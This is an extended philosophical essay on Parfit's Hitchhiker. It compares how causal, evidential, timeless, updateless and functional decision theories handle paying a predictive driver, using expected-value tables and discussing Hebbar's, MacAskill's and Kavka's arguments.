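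When the traveller considers refusing, she sets the town node to "refuse" and follows both arrows. One leads to her keeping her money at the cash machine, and the other leads to the driver, who probably foresees the refusal and leaves her behind, so that she never reaches the machine. Neither diagram has an arrow from the payment to the driver.

The case of the delirious traveller, who must authorise the payment without knowing where she is, isolates the effect of moving the intervention. She refuses under CDT. Under FDT, she authorises the payment if the driver can foresee her answer, because FDT puts the probability that he picked her up at 99% if she authorises it and 1% if she doesn't. An evidential decision theorist in her state would probably authorise it too, because doing so would be good evidence that the driver had picked her up.

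Once she can see that she is in town, the evidential decision theorist no longer wants to pay, but the functional decision theorist still does. Under FDT, an agent's observation determines which output she is choosing, but when she imagines choosing differently, she does not assume that she would still have seen the same thing.

### How good the driver has to be

Let death be worth 0, and let p be the driver's accuracy for both payers and refusers. A traveller whose algorithm returns "pay" reaches town with probability p and has $999,000 left after paying. One whose algorithm returns "refuse" reaches town only if the driver makes a mistake, which has probability 1 − p, and she then keeps $1,000,000.

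Paying: p × 999,000

Refusing: (1 − p) × 1,000,000

With a 99% accurate driver, these come to $989,010 and $10,000. A causal decision theorist forecasts the same figures in the desert, but in town she no longer uses them to choose.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not publish this calculation for the desert, but they publish an almost identical one for the transparent Newcomb problem, in which the chooser can see into both boxes. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if she predicts that the chooser, on seeing both boxes full, will leave the $1,000 behind. If the chooser takes the $1,000 when the second box is empty, their formulas give $990,010 for leaving the $1,000 when both boxes are full and $11,000 for taking it. Both figures are $1,000 higher than in the desert. Someone who finds the second box empty can still take the $1,000 in the first, while a traveller left in the desert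 gets nothing.

The two options in the desert are equally good when p × 999,000 = (1 − p) × 1,000,000, which gives p = 1,000,000 / 1,999,000, or about 0.50025. If the driver is more accurate than that, she should pay. If he is guessing and is right 50% of the time, paying is worth $499,500 and refusing is worth $500,000, so she should refuse.

A single accuracy figure hides the fact that some drivers are more generous than others. Suppose instead that the driver rescues a fraction r1 of those who would pay and a fraction r0 of those who would refuse. If the traveller values her life at L and the ride costs c, she should pay when

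r1 × (L − c) > r0 × L

or, after rearranging,

(r1 − r0) / r1 > c / L

The left-hand side is the proportion of a payer's chance of rescue that she would lose by being a refuser. The right-hand side, 0.001 in the standard case, is the price as a fraction of the value of her life.

Suppose a driver can barely read faces, and rescues 51% of payers and 50% of refusers. Being a refuser would reduce a payer's chance of rescue by about 2% (0.01 / 0.51), which is nearly twenty times the 0.1% loss needed to make paying worthwhile. Paying is worth $509,490 and refusing is worth $500,000, so she should pay him despite his poor judgement. The table below compares him with some other drivers, including two invented ones, one very reluctant to give lifts and one very willing.

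| Driver | Payers rescued | Refusers rescued | Value of paying $1,000 | Value of refusing | Price at which she stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | 99% | 1% | $989,010 | $10,000 | $989,899 |
| Greene | 90% | 10% | $899,100 | $100,000 | $888,889 |
| Right 70% of the time | 70% | 30% | $699,300 | $300,000 | $571,429 |
| Barely able to read faces | 51% | 50% | $509,490 | $500,000 | $19,608 |
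| Hardly ever stops | 2% | 1% | $19,980 | $10,000 | $500,000 |
| Picks up nearly everyone | 100% | 99.95% | $999,000 | $999,500 | $500 |

The driver who hardly ever stops improves a payer's chances of rescue by one percentage point, as does the driver who can barely read faces. Yet the traveller would pay the driver who hardly ever stops up to $500,000, compared with $19,608 for the other. She pays only if she is rescued, and this driver rarely rescues her, so even a very high price costs her little on average.

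The last row shows that logical decision theorists don't always keep their promises. This driver would almost certainly have taken her anyway. Being a payer improves her chance of rescue by only one in two thousand, which is worth $500 to her, so she should refuse to pay him $1,000.

The price limits also distinguish a logical decision theorist from a traveller who pays out of guilt. When the driver with 99% accuracy asks for $10,000, someone whose guilt would be as bad as losing $1,500 will refuse in town, and the driver can probably tell. A logical decision theorist compares an expected $980,100 for paying with $10,000 for refusing, so she pays, and in the desert she can honestly say that she will.

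### How TDT, UDT and FDT reach payment

The traveller should pay under all three theories, but the theories differ in what she varies and how she works out what would follow.

Timeless decision theory is the closest to CDT. Yudkowsky set it out in a 2010 paper, *Timeless Decision Theory*. He extended causal diagrams to represent correlated computations and treated the decision-maker as one of them. According to Arbital, such problems are generally easiest to set up with whole policies, but in the desert case it is enough to vary a single node, the output for "I am in town". What the traveller would do after being left behind doesn't influence the driver, so she can ignore it. She changes nothing before the "I am in town" node and then runs the model forward in the ordinary way. She finds that if she had not chosen to pay, she would have died in the desert, and she gets the same answer even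 after reaching town.

TDT is limited, though, because there is no general procedure for building causal diagrams that include logical facts. According to Arbital, it isn't even clear that the theory can represent anything more complicated than one exact algorithm running in two places.

Wei Dai (2009) introduced updateless decision theory, without diagrams, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai imagined an artificial intelligence that knows its own source code, S, has received some input, X, and must decide what S should return on X. Dai proposed treating the world as a program that calls S at various points. For each possible output, the AI works out how the world program would run if S returned that output on X, then chooses the output whose consequences it likes best. These include consequences that arise through other code that is logically equivalent to S, even if it is written differently.

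The desert case can be described in this way. The program first runs a routine for the driver, who estimates, usually correctly, what S returns on "I am in town". If his answer is "refuse", the program ends with the traveller's death. If it is "pay", the program moves her to town and calls S itself with that input, deducting $1,000 if S returns "pay". The output for "I am in town" therefore matters in two places, the driver's estimate and the payment. Averaging over the driver's mistakes gives the same two values as before, so S should return "pay".

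The traveller does not revise her probabilities in this calculation after learning that she is in town. Under Dai's proposal, she uses the input to identify which calls to S she is answering. She can ignore a possible world if it never calls S with that input and nothing in it depends on her answer. The history in which the driver leaves her behind fails the second condition because her answer affects how likely it is, so she has to count it.

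Dai did not specify how the AI would judge what follows logically from each output. He assumed it had a "mathematical intuition subroutine" for this, and said that handling uncertainty about mathematics was an open problem. In his first version, the AI also chose an output only for the input it actually received. In February 2010 he revised it so that the AI chooses a complete policy, with an output for every possible input.

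Functional decision theory combines the two approaches. The formula from 2017 has the traveller vary a single output in a diagram, much as in TDT. In a footnote, however, Yudkowsky and Soares say that they prefer a version in which she chooses among whole policies, and that the difference does not matter for any problem in their paper. Arbital builds policies into its formula for FDT, which has her choose the policy π with the highest value of

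Σ U(o) × P(Q = π ▷ o)

and then do whatever π prescribes for what she sees. U(o) is the utility of outcome o, and Q is the whole calculation she is now carrying out. The triangle means that she takes the probability of o on the supposition that, as a matter of logic, Q returns π.

In the desert case, choosing a policy amounts to choosing a single act. A policy has to cover two observations, being in town and being left behind, but she can pay only in town. A policy's value therefore depends only on whether it has her pay there.

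Arbital treats TDT as one way to interpret the triangle, using a causal diagram with logical nodes. Proof-based decision theory, another member of the family, takes "Q returns π" as a premise and looks for what can be proved from it. Researchers can run it as code, for instance to see how programs play a prisoner's dilemma against one another. It sometimes gives strange results, which Arbital takes as a sign that it captures the intended idea only some of the time.

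The choice between varying one output and varying a whole policy does matter in other problems. Arbital's example is the absent-minded driver, who can't remember whether he has already passed an exit. The probability that he is at the first exit depends on his policy for turning off, so he can't settle that probability before he chooses.

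## Paying when the rescue has already happened

Every calculation that favours paying includes a history in which the driver leaves the traveller behind. At the cash machine she knows this didn't happen, because she can see the street and the driver waiting for his money. People normally drop a possibility once they have ruled it out, so a logical decision theorist has to explain why this one stays in the calculation. Keeping it is probably the hardest step in the argument to accept.

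### What each theory does with the observation

CDT and EDT both treat "I am in town" as evidence. Before the traveller compares her acts, she discards every history in which she doesn't arrive, so both theories have her refuse to pay.

A functional decision theorist uses the observation only to find out which output she is choosing. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that she responds to a new observation by intervening on a different variable. When she sees that she is in town, she varies her output for being in town, and whether she ever got a lift depends on that output.

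The traveller goes through the same reasoning twice, first in the desert, when she tries to foresee what she will do, and again in town. The reasoning begins "I am in town", which is false in the desert. If she reasons in town "I am in town, so the lift is safe, so I'll keep the money", she reasons that way in the desert too, and the driver sees from her face that she won't pay.

One objection is that a traveller who follows FDT is nearly certain to be a payer and can rely on the driver to have seen it, so she could then, on reflection, keep the money. Yudkowsky and Soares answer the same objection for Newcomb's problem. The chooser may be almost sure that the box is full, but only because she is almost sure that her procedure returns "one box". If she supposes that it returns "two boxes", she no longer has grounds for that confidence.

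That answer is more convincing for a closed box than for the desert case. The chooser's belief about what is in a closed box comes from what she knows about herself, so it makes sense for her to drop it when she supposes that she is different. The traveller believes she is in town because she can see it, so she needs a further instruction to set aside what she sees, and the 2017 paper is not entirely clear about that instruction. Its general formula for FDT doesn't condition on the observation. But when Yudkowsky and Soares apply the formula to a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, they write an expression that conditions on seeing a full box, and then do a calculation in which the box may be empty.

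### Four ways to intervene on a logical fact

Vivek Hebbar took up this question in *Operationalizing FDT*, a post of 13 March 2026. In an ordinary causal diagram, there are two equivalent ways to describe the "do" operator. The chooser can cut the links leading into her act and then condition on the act, or she can cut those links and forget the values of everything that depends on the act before conditioning on it. These are equivalent because whatever depends on a physical act lies in the future, so she can't have observed it yet.

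In a logical diagram they come apart. The traveller's arrival depends on what her algorithm returns for "I am in town", and she has already observed her arrival. She could also forget it without cutting any links, which makes four combinations in all. With the usual stakes and a driver who is right 99% of the time, they work out like this:

| Links into the algorithm's output | Observed facts that depend on the output | Value of paying | Value of refusing | What she does |
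|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut | Remember | $999,000 | $1,000,000 | Refuses |
| Cut | Forget | $989,010 | $10,000 | Pays |
| Leave | Remember (this is EDT) | $999,000 | $1,000,000 | Refuses |
| Leave | Forget | $989,010 | $10,000 | Pays |

In the desert case, whether she pays depends on whether she forgets that she is in town, and cutting the links makes no difference. If she forgets, she pays without any commitment, but if she remembers, she pays only if she has committed herself beforehand, either by some device or by adopting a policy she won't reconsider.

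She forgets only as a step in the calculation and doesn't lose her memory. She still knows where the cash machine is. She also still knows how her arrival depends on the driver's forecast, because she needs this to work out what refusing would have led to.

The two versions that lead to payment can lead to different choices in other cases. Suppose the driver looks only at boots, and a careful temperament explains both sturdy boots and promise-keeping. The traveller is delirious and has to decide whether to authorise the payment without knowing whether he picked her up or what she has on her feet. If she cuts the links into her output, she refuses, because authorising the payment has no bearing on her temperament or her boots. If she leaves the links in place, authorising it is good evidence that she is careful, has sturdy boots and has been rescued, so she authorises it. Once she can see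 that she is in town, she keeps her money in both versions, because her arrival never depended on her output and so neither version has her forget it.

Hebbar uses a different case to separate the two versions. Early in life, someone finds a proof that she will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Burning the money has no influence on whether she dies, not even a logical one. If she leaves the links in place, she burns the money because doing so would be evidence that she will not die soon, but if she cuts them, she keeps it. Hebbar doubts that anyone could be in this position and is undecided between the two versions. Leaving the links in place also seems more likely to support cooperation with distant strangers who think alike, because one's own cooperation is evidence of theirs. Some people find this attractive and others count it against the theory.

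### What it takes to forget a fact

To forget the right things, the traveller must know which facts depend on her output. Hebbar suggests drawing a diagram of these dependencies by intuition and then testing it. For some pairs of facts, the diagram implies that learning one should not change her probability for the other once she knows the facts that connect them. If her probabilities don't fit, she revises the diagram. Hebbar concedes that a proper formal theory would not rely on an intuitive first draft.

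The test also fails when the agent is already certain of two facts. Learning one can't change her opinion of the other, so her probabilities no longer show whether the two are connected. Hebbar suggests some solutions, none in full detail. The agent could go back to the beliefs she held before she knew the facts. A logical inductor, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them in numbered steps, would give her definite earlier states to return to. Alternatively, she could call two facts connected when their shortest proofs share material, which she can check without pretending to be ignorant. A reader of the post replied that this would detect only facts that support one another, because having a proof of one statement never makes another harder to prove.

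Another problem is double counting. In the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, experimenters toss a fair coin and put a woman to sleep. They wake her once if the coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she can't remember any earlier waking. Suppose that on waking she considers tails twice as likely as heads, because tails leads to twice as many wakings. Each time, someone offers her a bet that wins $1 on tails and loses $3 on heads. She knows that she will answer the same way at every waking, so she expects to win $2 in total if the coin landed tails. Her expected gain is (2/3 × 2) − (1/3 × 3), or about 33 cents, and she accepts. But before the toss, she would have expected accepting to lose her 50 cents (1/2 × 2 − 1/2 × 3). On waking, she counts the second tails waking twice, once in her probability for tails and again in her winnings.

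This is a known problem for evidential decision theorists who revise their probabilities in this way. Hebbar thinks that FDT has it too, since a functional decision theorist also takes credit for everything that other instances of her algorithm do. The post's drastic remedy is that she never revises her probabilities on an observation, and uses what she sees only to choose which bets to make. Hebbar calls it very unfortunate that FDT and EDT need this remedy, because CDT generally does not.

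With this remedy, the traveller has less to forget, because she never revised her probabilities on seeing the town. Forgetting would still matter for anything she had worked out by argument, such as the conclusion that someone like her pays and that the driver must therefore have given her a lift.

### Choosing the policy beforehand

Updateless choice leads to payment more directly. In the desert or earlier, the traveller compares whole policies using the probabilities she has then, and the best policy has her pay if she reaches town. When she arrives, she follows it. She is certain that she is in town, but she doesn't use that knowledge to re-evaluate the policy.

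Dai's updateless decision theory doesn't require her to have done any of this in advance. She can work out the best policy for the first time at the cash machine, as long as she uses the probabilities she would have had before seeing that she had been rescued.

She can still respond to what she learns, because a policy can be as detailed as she likes. Suppose the driver might admit on the way that he can't read faces and tossed a coin. Her policy can be to pay if he reads faces and refuse if he tells her about the coin. When he tosses a coin, whether she would pay has no effect on whether he picks her up, so she loses nothing by refusing.

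Forgetting and updateless choice lead to different choices when the fact the traveller has learned doesn't depend on what she does. Suppose a stranger asks her for $1,000. He explains that if a certain digit of pi had been even, he would have given her $1,000,000, but only if he foresaw that she would pay him when it was odd. The digit is odd. This is a form of logical counterfactual mugging. Under Hebbar's version of FDT, she doesn't forget that the digit is odd, because her decision doesn't affect it, so she keeps her money. If she had chosen a policy before working out the digit, when odd and even seemed equally likely, paying would have had an expected value of $499,500 (half of $1,000,000 minus half of $1,000). An updateless traveller who still uses those probabilities therefore pays.

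That willingness is the main drawback of updateless choice. She hands over $1,000 for a benefit she knows she can't receive, whereas in the desert case she has already received the benefit. Someone who thinks she should pay the driver but not the stranger has a reason to prefer forgetting.

She also has to say which beliefs count as the ones she had "before". They might be her beliefs when the driver stopped, when she set out, or when she was born. The earlier the point, the less she knew, and she evaluates her policy by those beliefs even if they were badly mistaken. In the desert case they can be far off without changing the result, though other cases may leave less room for error. Suppose that at the chosen point she thought a driver like this one would probably be guessing, and would rescue half of payers and half of refusers. Paying is still the better policy as long as she gave him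 more than about one chance in 1,960 of being a real face reader with 99% accuracy.

Mathematical knowledge makes the starting point even harder to choose. The traveller has to do some reasoning to compare her policies, so she can't disregard everything she has worked out. Hebbar notes that the rule against learning from observation lets her work out a sum in her head but not learn the answer from a calculator, because reading it counts as an observation. Hebbar calls this boundary arbitrary and ugly but doesn't know of a better one.

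One can also reject forgetting altogether and hold that the traveller should pay only if she committed to paying or adopted an updateless policy in advance. Hebbar treats this as reasonable. On this view, a traveller who had never thought about such cases before reaching town would have no reason to pay.

### A driver who never errs

So far we have assumed that the driver occasionally makes mistakes. If he never does, every traveller who reaches town pays. This makes the case for paying harder to state, although one might expect it to strengthen that case.

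*Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the difficulty using a fare of $50. A traveller who never pays will never reach town, so "a refuser in town" is a contradiction. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so one can prove both that a refuser in town keeps her $50 and that she pays it. There seems to be no fact about what she would do in town, yet the driver is supposed to leave her behind because he foresees what she would do there.

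A causal decision theorist refuses as usual. An evidential decision theorist who knows that she is in town and that the driver is infallible gives refusing probability zero. The rule that excludes such acts leaves only paying, so she pays. The driver can foresee this, and she survives. If the driver had even the smallest chance of rescuing a refuser, she could consider refusing, would prefer it, and would probably die. It is hard to believe that her survival should depend on whether the error rate is tiny or exactly zero.

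Perhaps the driver instead predicts whether putting a traveller in town would be logically coherent, and picks her up only if it would be. *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* considers this and rejects it because it leaves the traveller without a definite disposition. "I won't pay if I find myself in this impossible situation" doesn't sound like a meaningful resolution, and since everything is true in a contradictory situation, all such situations look the same.

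The post's own solution is to have the driver predict how the hitchhiker responds to an input. The description "the driver stopped, and now I am in town" is ordinary data that one can give to any algorithm, even that of someone who will never observe what it describes. An algorithm that always refuses to pay returns "refuse" on this input. The driver can therefore predict her refusal, and he leaves her behind because of it.

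The formal version has three possible states of the world: the traveller is waiting in the desert, is in town, or is still in the desert after the driver has gone. Each state matches a sequence of observations. A routine converts the observations into a label for the state they describe, and the decision algorithm works from that label. No step requires the refuser to be in town. Her resolution also makes sense again, because it is now about what she would do if she received certain observations. If she did receive them, she would conclude that her model of the world was wrong, and she would still have to act.

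An update to the post acknowledges that updateless decision theory already works much like this. A policy can cover inputs that cannot occur. *Perfect Predictor*, a wiki page on the same subject, also gives this as the reason updateless decision theory avoids the difficulty.

The driver can use the solution to work out what to predict. But the traveller at the cash machine has to work out what would have happened if her algorithm had returned "refuse", so she still needs a way to trace the consequences of a false assumption.

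### What a 1% error repairs

One could avoid the contradiction by assuming that no real driver predicts perfectly. *Perfect Predictor* reports the common view that perfect prediction is physically impossible, and adds that even a machine with a copy of the chooser's program could malfunction.

Suppose the driver secretly draws a ticket numbered from 1 to 100. If he draws 1, he takes anyone to town. Otherwise he predicts perfectly who will pay and takes only those people. (*Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* uses 10,000 numbers.) He always rescues payers, so paying is worth $999,000. He rescues one refuser in a hundred, so refusing is worth $10,000 on average. A refuser can now end up in town, because the driver may draw 1 for her. Even if he drew 57, we can easily imagine that he had drawn 1 instead.

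But suppose the driver shows the traveller his ticket when they arrive, and it says 57. A refuser can't reach town with ticket 57, just as she can't be rescued by a perfect driver. The small error rate helps only while the traveller doesn't know whether this rescue was one of the errors. Under EDT, with the rule about zero-probability acts, she would pay a driver who always shows his ticket, unless it said 1, but refuse to pay one who keeps it in his pocket.

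Under FDT or an updateless policy, she pays on seeing 57 because her response to that observation is part of what the driver judged. If she sees 1, she can keep her money, because he would have taken her anyway and what she does on seeing 1 doesn't affect his judgement on the other ninety-nine numbers. This policy is worth $999,010 on average, $10 more than paying every time.

Treating a perfect driver as a nearly perfect one also changes the question. *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* points out that someone might reasonably want to act differently towards a perfect predictor than towards one with a very low error rate. And no matter how often the driver misreads people, the traveller is still supposing something logically impossible when she supposes that her own algorithm returns "refuse".

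### Reasoning from a false sum

Yudkowsky and Soares compare this supposition to imagining a different answer to 6288 + 1048. *Contaminated Worlds Theory*, an essay on a personal website, takes the comparison literally and considers what else would have to change. If the symbols keep their usual meanings, subtracting 1048 from both sides implies that 6288 is not equal to itself, and the same follows for every number. Alternatively, addition might be a slightly different operation with a built-in exception. The essay grants that logicians can model impossible worlds, but objects that FDT doesn't specify what depends on what when such a change is made.

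The same question arises in Parfit's Hitchhiker. For the argument to work, the driver's forecast has to change when we suppose that the traveller's algorithm returned "refuse" in town, but it isn't obvious what else should change. She might also break her other promises, and a friend who reasons as she does might break his.

Ordinary logic can't tell us what would happen if the traveller refused to pay, because it counts any "if" statement with a false first half as true. For a traveller who pays, "if I refuse, I die in the desert" is true, but so is "if I refuse, I become a billionaire". An agent that chooses by proving statements like these may prove a misleading one and act on it. Researchers call such misleading statements spurious counterfactuals.

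Even a more careful traveller can go wrong. Suppose she knows that she always picks the best option and that paying is worth $989,010. If she then supposes that she refuses, she must conclude that refusing is worth at least $989,010. Cutting the links into her output prevents this absurd conclusion. The fact that she picks the best option is upstream of her output, so once she cuts the links, she can't infer anything about how good refusing is from supposing that she refuses.

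If she leaves the links in place, she has to block the inference another way. Yudkowsky and Soares mention an evidential form of FDT that would condition on the algorithm's output. They could not define it because they had no formal account of probabilities conditional on a logically false statement.

Causal decision theorists, however, also reason from suppositions that can't be true. Hebbar imagines someone simulating a person three times in identical circumstances. The person decides deterministically, so all three copies must do the same thing. Each can press a button. If at least two press, she gets $1,000, and if exactly one presses, she loses $1. A causal decision theorist who expects the other copies not to press holds their choices fixed, concludes that pressing would cost her $1, and doesn't press. All three copies do the same and get nothing. The $1 loss was impossible, because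 one copy can't press unless they all do.

So the critics can't object to FDT merely because it involves impossible suppositions. Their stronger complaint is that causal decision theorists have a settled rule for what to hold fixed when they make such suppositions, while logical decision theorists so far have only a diagram that someone has to draw for them.

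## What ties the driver's judgement to the later payment

When a logical decision theorist supposes that her algorithm returned "refuse" in town, she also supposes that the driver judged her differently in the desert. Whether she is entitled to do so depends on how he judges her. We learn little more from the published versions of the case than that he reads faces or detects lies. He could do that in several ways, and only some of them make his judgement depend on what her algorithm returns in town, even if all are equally accurate.

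### A driver who simulates the traveller

Suppose the driver scans the traveller's brain, runs a model of it on a computer in his car, gives the model the input "I am in town" and sees whether it pays. This version of the desert case is the most like two calculators doing the same sum. If the traveller's algorithm returned "refuse" on that input, an accurate model would too. Yudkowsky and Soares start from the limiting case, in which a perfect model of a deterministic chooser always gives the same output as the chooser.

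The driver has to give his model of the traveller the input "I am in town". If he instead simulates asking her in the desert whether she will pay, he learns only what she would say to him. Causal and logical decision theorists would both say yes, so a driver who trusted this simulation would pick up either one. The traveller's output for "I am in town" would then make no difference to whether she is rescued, so even a logical decision theorist should keep her money.

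### A driver who reads her forecast

In most versions the driver judges by the traveller's face, which shows what she expects to do. She may be mistaken about what she will do, and he may misread her. Suppose that her forecast is right 90% of the time, that he reads it correctly 90% of the time, and that the two kinds of error are independent. His judgement then matches her later act 82% of the time, because either both are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both are wrong and the errors cancel out (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). Paying is worth 0.82 × 999,000, or $819,180, and refusing is worth 0.18 × 1,000,000, or $180,000, so she should pay.

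More generally, if f is the accuracy of her forecast and r is the accuracy of his reading, the overall accuracy is

½ + 2 × (f − ½) × (r − ½)

If either of them is only guessing, the overall accuracy is 50%, however accurate the other is. But neither has to be very accurate for paying to have the higher expected value. At 60% each, the overall accuracy is 52%, and the expected value is $519,480 for paying and $480,000 for not paying. To reach the usual 99% overall, each would have to be about 99.5% accurate.

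These sums assume that her forecast would have been different if her algorithm had returned something else. A forecast can be accurate without depending on the algorithm in this way. For example, she might expect to pay because her parents always told her she was honest. Even if they were right, she would also have believed them if they were wrong. Her forecast varies with her algorithm's output only to the extent that she works out what she would do.

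Most people's beliefs about what they will do presumably come partly from assumption and partly from accurate reasoning. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the traveller assumes she will pay, and a 20% chance that she thinks it through and gets it right. If her algorithm returns "pay", she always expects to pay, and a driver who reads faces with 90% accuracy rescues her 90% of the time. If it returns "refuse", she still expects to pay 80% of the time, and he rescues her 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). Paying has an expected value of $899,100, and refusing $740,000. She should still pay, and would do so at any price up to about $178,000.

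The driver's judgement depends on the later payment only if the traveller thinks through whether she will pay. A traveller who sincerely expects to pay, and would have expected to whatever her algorithm returned, gets her ride and loses nothing by keeping the money. So the argument relies heavily on the assumption, which Parfit and Yudkowsky both make, that she knows herself.

### A driver who detects only her present intention

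The driver might instead have a device that detects whether the traveller intends, at that moment, to pay him, but not whether the intention will last. Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, describes someone in a similar position. A billionaire offers her $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks her intention, and if she passes, the money reaches her bank in the morning, hours before she is due to drink, and she is then free to change her mind.

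If she plans to change her mind after midnight, she doesn't intend to drink. The billionaire's terms rule out hypnosis and any arrangement that would give her a reason to drink, such as signing an agreement to donate everything she owns to a political party she dislikes if she doesn't drink. Kavka concludes that people can't form intentions at will, any more than they can believe things at will. To intend an act, a person needs reasons for the act itself, and the million dollars is a reason only for having the intention.

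If people can't intend to do what they expect to have no reason to do, a causal decision theorist who has thought ahead will not get past the driver's device, because she expects to have no reason to pay in town. A logical decision theorist can intend to pay because she expects to have a reason, which is that the driver's judgement depends on her output. This may seem circular, since his judgement depends on her output only because she can't intend to pay without expecting to. The circle does no harm as long as she works out her output first. If her output were "refuse", she would foresee that, fail to form the intention, and stay in the desert.

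Philosophers disagree about what makes the intention impossible. Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, compares several explanations. Kavka's explanation is that a person can't intend an act if she believes she will have no good reason for it. Alfred Mele's counterexample is Ted, who is cursed to drink any toxin he comes across. Ted can decide only whether he drinks it intentionally, and his intentions last unless he finds a reason to drop them. He can therefore intend to drink and collect the million, although he has no good reason to drink. Mele concludes that the obstacle to intending an act is the belief that one won't even try to do it. Rudy-Hiller thinks it is the belief that one will have no motive, good or bad, that could explain the act.

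On any of these accounts, the obstacle is the person's belief about her own future. A traveller who has never considered what she will do in town has no such belief. She can sincerely intend to pay, pass the driver's test, and notice only at the cash machine that paying gains her nothing. Since she would have intended to pay whatever her algorithm returned, she can keep her money even under FDT. The driver's device is therefore a good guide to payment only for travellers who think ahead.

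Some philosophers reject Kavka's conclusion. According to Rudy-Hiller, the most prominent are David Gauthier and Edward McClennen. Gauthier thinks that someone who forms the intention to drink has a reason to drink, because drinking is part of the best course of action open to her. He assumes that she cannot form the intention and then not drink. The same argument would have the traveller in the desert pay, without referring to algorithms. Mele's *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle* (1996) criticises both Gauthier and McClennen.

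The puzzle arises even with an imperfect scanner. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, gives an example in which drinking is as bad as losing $100,000, and a lie detector recognises 90% of true statements and 80% of lies. Someone who intends to drink and says so can expect 0.9 × 1,000,000 − 100,000, or $800,000. Someone who doesn't intend to drink and lies about it can expect 0.2 × 1,000,000, or $200,000. If the toxin is mild enough, intending to drink has the higher expected value even when the detector is only slightly better than chance. Yet Wapner thinks a rational person can't act on the calculation, because she knows she will have no reason to drink when the day comes.

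The traveller in the desert faces slightly better terms than the drinker in Wapner's example, because a traveller whom the driver leaves behind pays nothing. The drinker suffers the illness even if the billionaire wrongly withholds the money. With a fare of $100,000 and a 90% chance of rescue, being a payer is worth $810,000.

### A driver who goes by people who look like her

If the driver knows only that most people who look like the traveller keep their promises, his judgement would be the same whatever her algorithm returned. Under FDT she therefore does not pay, as when he judges her only by her boots.

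In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill (2019) points out that the predictor in Newcomb's problem need only do better than chance, so she may know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. He thinks most predictors work like this. A functional decision theorist would then take both boxes in the great majority of Newcomb problems, although the intuition in favour of taking one was supposed to motivate the theory. An early reader suggested that the theory's defenders could simply accept this. MacAskill replied that the case for taking one box had never seemed to depend on the predictor's method.

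In the desert case, the driver's method of judging makes a practical difference. Suppose the driver goes by looks and rescues 99% of travellers who look like the hitchhiker. Among those travellers, a payer can expect $989,010 and a refuser $990,000. Being a refuser doesn't make someone with her looks more likely to die. The argument that she should pay because refusers die in the desert therefore gives her no reason to pay this driver.

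Other statistics are harder to classify. The driver may know that the traveller paid the last ten people who rescued her. If her algorithm returned "refuse" today, would it also have returned "refuse" on those ten occasions, when the circumstances were a little different? The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed a version of the FDT paper for a journal, raised a general form of this question in a blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory*. When we suppose that FDT gives a different output for one problem, the theory doesn't specify whether its outputs for other problems stay the same. If they change too, a functional decision theorist may choose an act because a different act has advantages in some other problem.

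The driver may instead have met fifty followers of FDT, all of whom paid, and recognise the traveller as another. His prediction then rests only on statistics. But if FDT recommended refusing, the other fifty would presumably have refused too, and his statistics would be different. By this reasoning, she should pay.

### Small changes in how the driver works

MacAskill objects that no sharp line separates a prediction from a mere statistical regularity, yet the right choice under functional decision theory (FDT) depends on which one the chooser faces. He imagines a physical process that makes people tend to take one box and also causes money to be in it. Under FDT, the chooser should take both boxes. He then adds an agent who looks at the process and puts in the money if she sees that it will lead the chooser to take one box. Now the chooser should presumably take only one. MacAskill finds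 it arbitrary that adding the agent should matter so much. There are also cases in between, such as an agent who only partly understands what she is doing, so at some point a tiny physical change would reverse which choice is rational under FDT.

The face-reading driver is one of these cases. The traveller's character makes her blush, and the driver reacts to the blush. We could replace him with a driverless car whose door stays shut if a sensor detects a blush. The car predicts nothing in any interesting sense, but if the traveller blushes because she has worked out that she won't pay, the blush still varies with her algorithm's output, and a traveller who would refuse to pay still stays in the desert.

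This suggests that the source of the blush matters, not the driver's sophistication. MacAskill's example then needs more detail about the physical process. If the process is the chooser's way of making decisions, she should take one box with or without the agent. If it is something like a lesion that gives her a taste for single boxes, she should take both in either case. Yudkowsky and Soares did invite the objection, because they distinguished a predictor from a lesion by saying that the predictor models the chooser and reasons about her.

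There will still be borderline cases, but the traveller loses little by choosing wrongly near the border. Suppose that, before she knows whether the driver will take her, she gives probability q to his reading being 99% accurate and dependent on her output. Otherwise, he takes 99% of people who look like her, whatever they would do. Paying has an expected value of $989,010 in both cases, while refusing has an expected value of $990,000 − $980,000q. The two are equal when q is about one in 990, and they differ by only a few dollars when q is very close to that. Anyone who maximises expected utility reverses some of her choices at points like this.

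MacAskill could answer that q measures the traveller's ignorance, and that someone who knew every physical detail of the car would not be ignorant in this way. FDT's defenders would then have to say that dependence itself comes in degrees, and they have no way of measuring it.

### Whether any fact settles what a system computes

MacAskill's other objection applies even to the driver who runs a simulation. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. Perhaps it works out each sum and then reverses the sign. Or perhaps people in that country use the minus sign to mark positive numbers, and it runs the same algorithm as ours with different notation. MacAskill thinks the calculators are just two physical processes, and whether they run the same algorithm depends on how we choose to interpret them. If so, there is no fact about whether the driver's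 computer runs the traveller's algorithm, and therefore no fact about what the traveller should do under FDT.

The calculators are not the best example for his purpose. The argument requires only that both displays would have been different if the sum had come to something else, whatever the minus sign means. Similarly, it doesn't matter whether a "1" on the driver's screen means "pay", as long as he opens the door when he sees it.

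He has a stronger version. On most accounts of physical computation, a system runs an algorithm if we can match its physical states to the algorithm's steps, and many systems allow many such matches. Some process in the US economy might match the traveller's algorithm. If so, when she supposes that her algorithm returned "refuse", she must also suppose a different economy, although the economy has nothing to do with her choice. To rule this out, we would need to specify which matches count. Yudkowsky and Soares do not do so, and they take no position on what kind of thing a computation is.

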